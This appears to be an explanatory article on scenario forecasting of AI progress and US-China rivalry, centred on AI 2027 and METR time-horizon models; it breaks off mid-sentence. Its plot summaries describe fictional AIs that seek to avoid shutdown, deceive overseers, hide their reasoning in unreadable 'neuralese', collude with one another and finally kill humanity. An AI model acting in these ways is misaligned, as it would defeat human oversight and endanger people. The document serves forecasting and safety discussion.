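# Scenario forecasting of advanced AI and US-China competition to 2030

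## What a scenario forecast is

Scenario forecasting means writing out a possible future as a sequence of events, usually with dates and numbers. In work on advanced AI, the sequence tends to cover the next five or ten years and describes what AI systems become able to do, how the companies that build them behave, and how governments respond, especially those of the United States and China. Military planners, oil companies and climate scientists used scenarios long before AI researchers did. The best-known example about AI is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, previously worked at OpenAI.

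People use "forecast" to mean several different things, and much of the disagreement over AI scenarios comes from mistaking one kind of forecast for another. The full automation of coding illustrates the differences.

### One event in three forms

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls the event Automated Coder and defines it as the arrival of an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

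A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a certain date. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60 percent. The group's numerical model had produced 70 percent, which Halstead thought too confident. His estimate assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing them down. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a harder milestone in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. That milestone is an AI that replaces a company's human researchers as well as its programmers. The 60 percent estimate is therefore out of date and serves here only as an example of the format. Even a current estimate would leave out who reaches the milestone first and what happens next.

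A scenario forecast places an event in a chain of causes and consequences. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, summarizes its plot in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. OpenBrain, the fictional leading US company, comes close to fully automating coding in early 2027. China responds by stealing OpenBrain's model, which narrows the gap between the two countries and intensifies the race. A reader can dispute any link in the chain, for example by arguing that the theft might fail or that automating coding might take a year longer.

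This detail makes the scenario as a whole less likely to come true. Ten independent details that are each 80 percent likely have only about an 11 percent chance of all coming true. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its chosen level of detail, and that they gave the particular goals its AIs develop perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance. Pointing out that one detail is unlikely is therefore a weak criticism, and it is fairer to question the story's date and general shape.

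Choosing the most likely event at every step of a scenario does not work. Lifland gives the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something very strange happens. A scenario that always follows the most likely outcome would contain no strange events, yet the chance of at least one over two years is about 52 percent.

Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought the event was as likely as not, had slipped from 2027 to 2028 before publication. This is according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario. The team kept 2027 in the title because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Most of the team had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", a weaker claim than many readers took from the title.

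In a scenario set, coding is automated in some futures and not in others. The simplest sets cross two uncertain factors. Convergence Analysis, a research group, gives an example with three dates for human-level AI and three levels of difficulty in making it safe, which yields nine futures. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, started from nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations. The question closest to the automation of coding was whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. The team threw out combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. It offers these as futures to prepare for and does not predict which will happen. Its own beliefs still affected which combinations it threw out. It excluded every future with a US-China arms race but no automated research,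 because it thought governments would not race for anything less.

### From nuclear war to AI

Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, wrote step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might start, spread and end. Nobody had statistics on such wars, so he could not extrapolate from past trends. Kahn borrowed the word "scenario" from film-making and used the stories to make planners think through decisions they preferred to avoid. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and other planners at the oil company Shell adapted the method for business. They gave managers several possible futures instead of one forecast, including one in which oil producers held back supply and the price jumped. The 1973 oil embargo soon followed, and Shell's scenarios became the model for corporate planning.

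AI forecasters have a problem similar to Kahn's. Convergence Analysis points out that there are no past cases from which to estimate how often a society survives the arrival of very powerful AI. Experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. In one tournament, AI specialists and forecasters with strong track records debated the risk of extinction for months without converging. Scenario writers face the same ignorance, so these difficulties don't make scenarios more accurate than probabilities. Convergence Analysis recommends using scenarios alongside probability forecasts, partly because they help identify which questions are worth forecasting.

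Writing a dated story forces forecasters to specify what happens and when, which a general claim such as "AI will transform the economy" leaves open. The *AI 2027* team tried to write a good ending in which the world slows down for longer than two or three months to make AI safe. Lifland told AXRP that they could not produce a version that seemed realistic to them, because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were too hard to believe. This is evidence about the team's views as well as about the world, but the attempt did identify which assumptions they found implausible.

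A dated story can also be checked against events. The AI Futures Project describes its procedure as writing down a concrete trajectory, waiting to see whether events are roughly on track, and then shifting the forecast faster or slower. Kokotajlo had already written "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Astral Codex Ten judged it remarkably good but also identified specific errors. For example, the story put US restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and the rise it predicted in AI-written propaganda did not happen.

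The team also wanted to persuade readers. Lifland says they hoped a story would feel more real than an abstract argument and reach more people, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them engaging. This calls for some caution, because vivid details make a scenario easier to believe but less likely to come true as described.

### Compute, algorithms and the feedback loop

Most AI scenarios divide progress into compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI systems, and algorithms, the methods used to train them. A better algorithm reaches the same ability with less compute. Forecasters multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". If a company trains its next model with four times the compute and methods that are twice as efficient, effective compute grows eightfold. Training data fits awkwardly into this division, and Lifland suspects that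 a shortage of good data would delay progress a little.

Adding compute takes a great deal of money, along with chip factories and power stations, which are slow to build and fairly visible from outside. Better algorithms come from people who have ideas, write code and run experiments, and AI can take over some of that work without anyone building a new data centre.

A more capable AI speeds up research, which produces a still more capable AI, which speeds up research further. In *AI 2027*, this feedback loop leads in about a year from automated coding to superintelligence, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

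Whether a real loop would run that fast depends on whether each gain in research speed outweighs the growing difficulty of the next discovery. Compute also limits the loop, because experiments use it up however quickly an AI can think of them. A better algorithm doesn't help until the company has trained a model with it. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in 2026, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

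By late 2026 there was some evidence that the loop had started. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with about 80 percent of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI assistance. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, a figure forecasters call an AI R&D progress multiplier.

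The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. A faster pace is still far from research without people. In observations from September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

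This multiplier is different from the speed-up that AI gives one person. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Claude models. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the older Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure compares a newer model with an older one on a single task. A whole company speeds up by less than its staff do, because the staff still wait for experiments to finish, so an overall multiplier of 1.7 implies a much larger speed-up in their individual work.

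All this work produces a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training the model may be very expensive, but copying the file is cheap, and anyone who copies it can run the model if they have enough chips. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train better models, are also worth stealing because they help the thief build the next model. Theft therefore matters a great deal in scenarios about the United States and China.

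### The time horizon

Forecasters need a measure of AI ability that remains useful after models master individual tests. Many use METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

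According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reported in May 2026 that the best public models had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent success, with a range from 5 to 61 hours. At 80 percent success, it was about an hour and a half. METR thought the companies' unreleased models were probably at 16 hours or more, but it warns that measurements above roughly 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks.

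The growth rate of horizons matters more to scenario writers than their current length. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes horizons doubling a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had revised their estimates of the current doubling time to between four and four and a half months. Horizons that double every four months grow eightfold in a year, so small differences in the assumed rate soon produce large differences in forecast dates.

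Extending the trend line for AI time horizons wrongly assumes that equal multiples of task length are equally hard steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The tasks are also self-contained and a computer can score them, so they may not represent most jobs, which are messier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 percent success, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The benchmark horizons were converted from another index, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the gap is so large that it would remain even after correcting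 for a lot of error. METR has been moving towards harder tasks, and its November update added much longer and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports continued exponential growth on some abilities alongside weakness in judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

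### The two countries, and who writes the scenarios

In late 2026 the United States is ahead of China by months in model quality and by a much wider margin in compute. In August the AI Futures Project cited a gap of about seven months in model quality. It thought 12 percent was still a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute, but said it didn't have a great sense of the true figure. It saw no sign that Beijing had merged the country's AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in *AI 2027*. A seven-month lead could matter a great deal if takeoff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, lasts a year, but would matter much less if it lasts a decade. The lead also depends on keeping secrets, and Lifland and colleagues believe China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that replaces human researchers, and maybe the weights.

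Organisations write scenarios for different purposes. The AI Futures Project aims to predict what will happen and to give critics something specific to disagree with. Its later *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is closer to a proposal, built around an international agreement to hold back AI development. RAND, where Kahn once worked, now runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants play senior officials in an invented crisis. In the game Intelligence Rising, players act out the race between companies and states. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) and the CFG scenarios are for policymakers who have to make decisions before they know how AI will develop.

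## A written scenario, month by month

Daniel Kokotajlo worked out the method behind *AI 2027* four years earlier, when he wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) for a workshop on imagined futures. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. He argued that most writers choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future.

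In the essay, companies build ever larger models through 2023 amid mounting hype, which fades in 2024 because many new products disappoint. In 2025, AIs learn to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, at expert level. The same techniques produce assistants that do useful paid work in 2026. Kokotajlo also writes at length about propaganda. By the end of his story, the internet has split into four territories, where AI systems filter and promote opinions for the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. He admitted that he often found a step implausible but kept it because he couldn't think of a better one.

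The essay stops just before AIs take over. Kokotajlo later explained that the takeover happens in his unfinished draft for 2027, which he put aside because he found takeover difficult to write about. He suspected that many readers who expected advanced AI to be more than 20 years away had found the story reasonable without noticing that it was heading toward takeover. *AI 2027* continues past the point where the essay stops and reaches an ending.

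### How the team wrote it

Eli Lifland told AXRP that he wrote most of the first draft of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* in early 2024, over a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on compute and security. The notes to *AI 2027* describe the same forward procedure as in 2021. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the whole story and began again, which they did "many times" according to the PDF edition (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

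The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people role-play companies and governments in an invented crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project thanks reviewers with views as different as those of Yoshua Bengio, who warns of extinction, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of today's language models. The reviewers did not necessarily agree with the result. The team says the exercises forced it to be concrete about strategy, but it mostly does not identify which plot events came from them.

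The group also published numerical forecasts alongside the story, but the story's dates did not simply come from them. Lifland told AXRP that the team did much of the compute forecast early and copied its numbers into the story. For the AIs' goals, the team wrote out several hypotheses and used the one it thought most likely. The forecasts of when AI automates coding, and of how quickly superintelligence follows, mostly came later. They helped the team space out the milestones, but moving the story to 2028 or doubling the length of takeoff would have required a great deal of rewriting.

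The date in the title therefore reflects Kokotajlo's judgement when the project began more than it reflects a model. As Lifland remembers it, Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so companies mainly had to train that ability.

The team finished the race ending first, because it followed what seemed most plausible at each step. They then wrote a slowdown ending from the same branching point to show a more hopeful outcome, which took several drafts. Lifland told AXRP that they also wrote the second ending because asking what success would look like helped them find the decisions that mattered, and because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were.

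### From unreliable assistants to a stolen model

The scenario opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a meal or add up a spreadsheet but often make mistakes. By the end of the year OpenBrain, the fictional US leader, is building data centres that could train a model with 10^28 arithmetic operations. That is 500 times the roughly 2 × 10^25 used for GPT-4, which the authors round up to a thousand. The other US companies are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that are good at AI research, hoping to outpace its US rivals and China.

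In early 2026 its new model, Agent-1, makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, even counting the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. This figure excludes growth in compute, which accounts for about half of all AI progress in the scenario, so overall progress speeds up by only about a quarter.

The AI Futures Project based the story up to this point largely on straight-line extrapolations of compute, algorithms and benchmark scores through 2026, and considers this part much better grounded than what follows. The 1.5 figure still required some judgement, because a benchmark measures how well an AI does set tasks, not how fast a company's research moves.

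China enters the race in mid-2026. DeepCent, its fictional leading company, is about six months behind OpenBrain and short of chips. Hawks in the party persuade the General Secretary, who had distrusted software companies, to begin nationalising AI research. Companies start to share their findings, and a new high-security zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power station receives more than 80 percent of China's new AI chips. The chip numbers come from the team's compute estimates, but the General Secretary's change of mind is the team's guess about politics and isn't extrapolated from a trend.

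China's spies also start planning to steal OpenBrain's model weights. They believe they may succeed only once, since OpenBrain would tighten security afterwards. Chinese leaders must therefore choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, and they decide to wait.

By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress. It designs and runs experiments almost as well as the best human experts. Its "research taste", the ability to choose which questions are worth studying, is much weaker, matching that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. OpenBrain does not release the model, but in February shows it to US officials, who are most interested in its ability to hack. The President decides against nationalising the company and instead tightens the security requirements in its defence contract.

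These come too late, and China copies the weights that same month. The President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but by then China has moved 40 percent of its AI compute into the protected zone, and the attacks do little damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

The theft is based on the team's security forecast, which uses RAND's scale for rating which attackers a company can withstand. The AI Futures Project says on its About Us page that it is unlikely any AI company will soon be secure enough to stop China. That supports a theft at some point, but the choice of Agent-2 as the target and February as the date is storytelling. Even with the stolen model, DeepCent is progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace in August, mainly because it has fewer chips.

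### Coding without people

In March 2027, OpenBrain reaches the story's central milestone with Agent-3, a superhuman coder, meaning it can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as with humans alone, because experiments remain slow and each additional programmer helps less.

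From here the loop between better AI and faster research takes over. The AI Futures Project gives these speeds for OpenBrain's algorithmic research:

| Date in the story | Algorithmic progress compared with humans alone | Situation at OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times | Agent-1 assists human researchers |
| January 2027 | 3 times | Each researcher manages a team of Agent-2 copies |
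| March 2027 | 4 times | Agent-3 automates coding |
| June 2027 | 10 times | Agent-3 copies run most of the research; most staff can no longer contribute |
| August 2027 | 25 times | DeepCent's AIs manage 10 times |
| September 2027 | 50 times | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human |

The case for a superhuman coder in March 2027 rests partly on the trend in METR's time horizons, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. If the doubling continued to speed up, by March 2027 AIs would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a skilled person years. The team then estimated how far such tests fall short of real work. For each later milestone, they estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it and shortened that time according to how much AI would help.

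The scenario also depends heavily on two inventions made in March. One is a training cycle in which a model uses extra computation to reach better answers, and its successor learns to produce answers of that quality quickly. Earlier versions worked for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the result. In the story, AIs have become good enough at judging other work that the cycle can be extended to less clear-cut tasks.

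The other invention is called neuralese. The AIs of 2025 reason by writing notes to themselves in words, and each word or fragment carries only about 17 bits of information. In neuralese, the model feeds its internal numbers back into itself, and these could carry more than a thousand times as much information. People can't read these numbers, so OpenBrain's researchers lose their easiest way to see what a model is thinking.

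The AI Futures Project knew of no leading company that used neuralese in its best models in April 2025, but guessed that its benefits would outweigh its costs by April 2027. If that guess was wrong and AIs still reasoned in mostly honest English, the group says, they would be much easier to catch misbehaving, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

### The state moves in

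US officials react more slowly than the technology changes. In May the government requires security clearances for everyone working on OpenBrain's models, and some foreigners and people sympathetic to AI safety lose their posts. Britain's AI Security Institute had an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only public releases as deployment, so the British learn nothing. In July the company releases a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini, and declares that it has achieved artificial general intelligence. OpenBrain's net public approval is minus 35 percent.

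By August the White House regards AI as an arms race. It wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the last Chinese spy. It also draws up plans to give OpenBrain the trailing US companies' data centres under the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry. It asks the Pentagon to prepare strikes on data centres in China. Diplomats consider an arms-control treaty, but most officials would rather extend America's lead, and Chinese overtures lead to no agreement.

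DeepCent is only two months behind at this stage. But at 10 to 25 times the normal pace, two months of work equals roughly two to four years of algorithmic research by humans alone, which helps explain why both governments see such a small gap as decisive.

Kokotajlo and colleagues base almost all of this political plot on their own judgement, and they often say so. For example, they specify the legal form of the contract between OpenBrain and the Pentagon, but say in a note that they are not at all confident in it and chose it to be concrete. Their larger claim is that officials become deeply involved only after coding is automated.

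### Agent-4 and the October vote

OpenBrain trains its models to absorb a written specification of the goals and rules they should follow. But most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks, and it rewards honesty reliably only where someone can check the answer. Agent-2 turns out mostly as intended. Agent-3 tries to look good to its overseers, though it does not work against them. Agent-4, in September, is what AI researchers call misaligned. It has goals of its own, which are to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It treats the specification as a constraint, much as an ambitious chief executive might treat regulations.

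OpenBrain's safety researchers find several inconclusive signs that Agent-4 is working against them. They ask the company to shelve it and return to Agent-3. In October someone leaks their memo to the New York Times, which causes a public outcry. The government sets up an Oversight Committee with the company. Some members want to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is weak and that a pause could let China take the lead.

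No trend or model supports this part of the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose one set of goals for the AI from a list of candidates, and they say that researchers do not agree on which goals such systems would have. They add that the company might very plausibly never have noticed the misalignment. The scenario assumes the company was lucky enough to notice it, which is the only reason the committee has a decision to make.

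### The race ending

In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not their cause. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. China is now three months behind, and its leader is frightened by evidence from Chinese researchers that AIs may be misaligned. The leader offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning.

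Superintelligence arrives in December. By then Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, and most of them come to depend on it. AI 2027 calls this probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. It deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 an irresistible power of persuasion, and says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist, since many important people already want to believe that it is safe.

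In the scenario, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 where AIs direct the building of factories, robots and weapons. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. The scenario's estimate of how fast such an economy could grow draws on the conversion of factories in the Second World War and on the fact that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. A robot economy that doubled at that rate would grow far faster than today's human economy, which takes about 20 years to double. These comparisons make rapid growth conceivable, but they are much weaker evidence than a trend because nobody has yet built a factory system that reproduces itself.

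By 2029 both countries have vast new arsenals, and they agree to disarm. As part of the treaty they replace their AIs with a new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both peoples but actually serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it. The robot economy keeps expanding until people are in its way, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

Lifland told AXRP that once people have handed everything over to misaligned AIs, the choice of weapon matters little to the outcome. The AIs wait until 2030 to be almost certain that they can survive without people. The AI Futures Project compares writing this part to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player, so its confidence in the general outcome should not extend to the sequence of events.

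### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them contradicting one another. The contradictions convince the company's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in English, so researchers can read its reasoning and learn from it. Safer-1 makes algorithmic research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4 by then.

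OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of the next five US companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent. In December the US and Chinese governments discuss a pause, including ways to monitor each other's chips, but agree on nothing. The obstacle is political, since neither wants to be seen giving in.

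Researchers use Safer-1 as a test case and by January 2028 develop Safer-2, which has the goals they intended. Safer-2 helps build a more capable successor, which in turn helps build Safer-4, a superintelligence, in April 2028. The slowdown delays superintelligence by about four months compared with the race ending. Researchers need only three months to get from a dangerous model to a trustworthy one, and the AI Futures Project concedes that its technical assumptions here are optimistic. Although the researchers' methods work in this ending, Lifland told AXRP that the people in it can't be confident of that.

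The second half closely follows the race ending, with robot factories, an arms build-up and a treaty that replaces both countries' AIs with a shared one. This time only the Chinese AI is misaligned. In July 2028 it secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts and reports the bargain to the White House, while Chinese leaders believe they have signed an ordinary peace treaty. The US Vice President wins the November election. By 2029 new medicines and a basic income have ended most hardship, though inequality has soared. Around 2030, AI-assisted protests bring down the Chinese government without bloodshed, and countries join a world federation under obvious American control.

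This ending is happy mainly in comparison with extinction. A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the superintelligence in 2028, and the scenario leaves open whether it ever gives up that power. In their notes, the authors describe the ending as a guess at how humanity might muddle through, with a lot of luck and some decent people winning power struggles, and they do not recommend it as a plan.

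### Rivals one month behind

Both endings assume that OpenBrain is well ahead of its American competitors. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (January 2026), Steven Veld drops this assumption. Several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and Veld supposes that this continues through 2027. Two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, enter 2027 one month behind OpenBrain. In the original scenario, its lead is three to nine months. Veld also departs from the slowdown ending at the point where OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

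A smaller lead over its American rivals would change OpenBrain's October decision, even if everything else stayed the same. In *AI 2027*, the committee weighs the danger of Agent-4 against a Chinese company two months behind. If NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs were one month behind, OpenBrain would lose its lead to an American competitor before China could catch up if it slowed down. One company's committee could no longer slow the race, because the government would have to restrain three companies at once. The government would also have to act sooner, because the President merges the trailing companies in November, a month after the vote, and a rival one month behind would have caught up by then.

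The United States would also have more than one powerful AI. The original scenario has one American system and one Chinese system, which can settle their differences in a single bargain. If there were several systems with different goals, it would be harder to predict whether they would report one another to their developers or conspire.

### How far one path can be trusted

The AI Futures Project becomes much less confident in its forecast at two points. The first is the end of 2026, when AI begins to have a large effect on the speed of AI research and trend lines stop being a good guide. The second is April 2027, just after the theft and the superhuman coder. The team starts its tabletop exercise there because it is the last moment in the story that feels anything like a robust prediction. Players who start there reach very different results. Sometimes governments leave everything to the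 leading company, sometimes China invades Taiwan, and a few games end in a world war. The two published endings are therefore a small sample of the futures that could follow from the scenario's premises.

The speed of events is just as uncertain. The authors thought that the progress they describe over 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. The political plot only works at something close to the speed they chose, because Congress could hardly hold a hearing in ten weeks, while five years would leave time for elections and treaty negotiations.

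A story is also hard to revise. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median estimate for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and it planned to revise its estimates every quarter. But the superhuman coder in *AI 2027* still arrives in March 2027, because changing the date would also mean changing the story's elections, chip numbers and state of the race with China.

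A single story is more useful for checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent. Someone who thinks that stealing a model would put China level with the United States has to explain where China would get the chips to run it and to train the next one. Someone who expects a pause to solve the problem has to say how long it would last and what rivals would do in the meantime. The team invited critics to write their own continuation from the point where they thought the story first went wrong, and offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative.

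## Models of AI progress and automated research

Numerical models are easier to revise than stories because a forecaster can change one assumption and see how far the predicted date moves. The AI Futures Project published two models alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025. One estimates when a company will have a superhuman coder, and the other estimates how long superintelligence will take to follow. Both rely heavily on guesswork, as the group acknowledged in disclaimers it added that December. But the arithmetic is simple enough that a reader can redo it by hand and see which guesses affect the results most.

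### Extending the time-horizon trend

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) extended METR's trend in time horizons to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent success. They assumed that horizons were doubling every 4.5 months, a rate between METR's long-run trend and the faster pace since 2024.

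They then had to choose the horizon at which an AI counts as a superhuman coder, and they disagreed widely. Lifland thought such an AI would need to complete real projects that take the best programmers about six months. METR's tasks are tidier than real projects, and the people METR times don't know the code in advance. In one comparison, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's software. Lifland therefore set the threshold on METR's scale at 10 years of work, with an 80 percent range from one month to 1,200 years.

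Jurkovic set the threshold at a time horizon of a month and a half. The people METR times have a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so Jurkovic thought AI might outperform humans at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years.

A year of work here means 2,000 hours. Lifland's threshold is therefore 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the 15-minute starting point, and reaching it takes a little over 16 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months each, they take 73 months. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent less time than the one before, they last 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on, and all of them fit into 37 months. The date moves by three years, although the starting point, the threshold and the current growth rate are the same. Counting from March 2025, the results are:

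| Growth of the time horizon | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months of work) | Lifland's threshold (10 years of work) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10 percent less time | 29 months (August 2027) | 37 months (April 2028) |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months (December 2028) | 73 months (April 2031) |
| Each doubling takes 10 percent more time | 71 months (February 2031) | 168 months (March 2039) |

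The full model adds about four months to these dates for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than they have released. It also includes faster progress as AI starts to help with research. Lifland put the chance of steady growth at 45 percent, accelerating growth at 45 percent, and slowing growth at 10 percent.

The simulation drew random values from each forecaster's ranges thousands of times. Lifland's median was August 2027, earlier than any date in his column of the table. It was earlier because the simulation included help from AI, and a bug in the code exaggerated that effect.

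Lifland and Jurkovic had two reasons to expect horizon growth to accelerate. Horizons had grown faster since 2024, although they noted that this rested on few data points. They also thought that a person needs fewer extra skills to go from one-month to two-month projects than from one-day to two-day projects. They were unsure whether this would hold for AIs, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

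### Adding what the tests leave out

Lifland gave more weight to another method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AIs match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks that experts attempt for up to eight hours. It then adds time for each way in which the benchmark is easier than the job. Professional forecasters at a company called FutureSearch made their own estimates, and these are the medians in months at the 2024 pace of progress:

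| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Very large bodies of code | 3 | 11 |
| Working from vague instructions without automatic tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 2 |
| The particular work of an AI company | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 13.5 |
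| Anything the forecasters missed | 5.5 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch, though these totals are rough because medians of skewed ranges don't add exactly. Much of the disagreement is about working without automatic tests. On RE-Bench, AI agents can check their scores at any time and did so 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Most research has no such score. Lifland's estimate for this gap is six months, with a range from less than one month to nearly four years.

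By this method, Lifland's median date for the arrival of a superhuman coder was December 2028, and FutureSearch's was 2032. When the forecasters also considered factors outside the models, Lifland's estimate was 2030, FutureSearch's was 2033 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Yet 2027 was one of the most likely single years in every version of the model. The median is later than the most likely year because the range of possible dates extends much further after that year than before it.

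### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The other model, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), begins where this one ends and divides the remaining progress to superintelligence into three steps. The coder first becomes a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human at choosing experiments as well as running them. It then becomes a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than any human at AI research, and finally a superintelligence, which is vastly better at everything.

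For each step they ask how long people would need without any help from AI and with a fixed supply of chips. They then divide by the AI R&D progress multiplier, which rises during the step:

| Step | Years for humans alone (median) | Multiplier, from start to end | Time with AI (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4, with a 15 percent chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
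| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Take the 19-year step. At a constant multiplier of 25 it would last about nine months, and at 250 less than one. The model raises the multiplier by equal ratios, so that it is about 79 when the AI is halfway there. The time for the whole step is then

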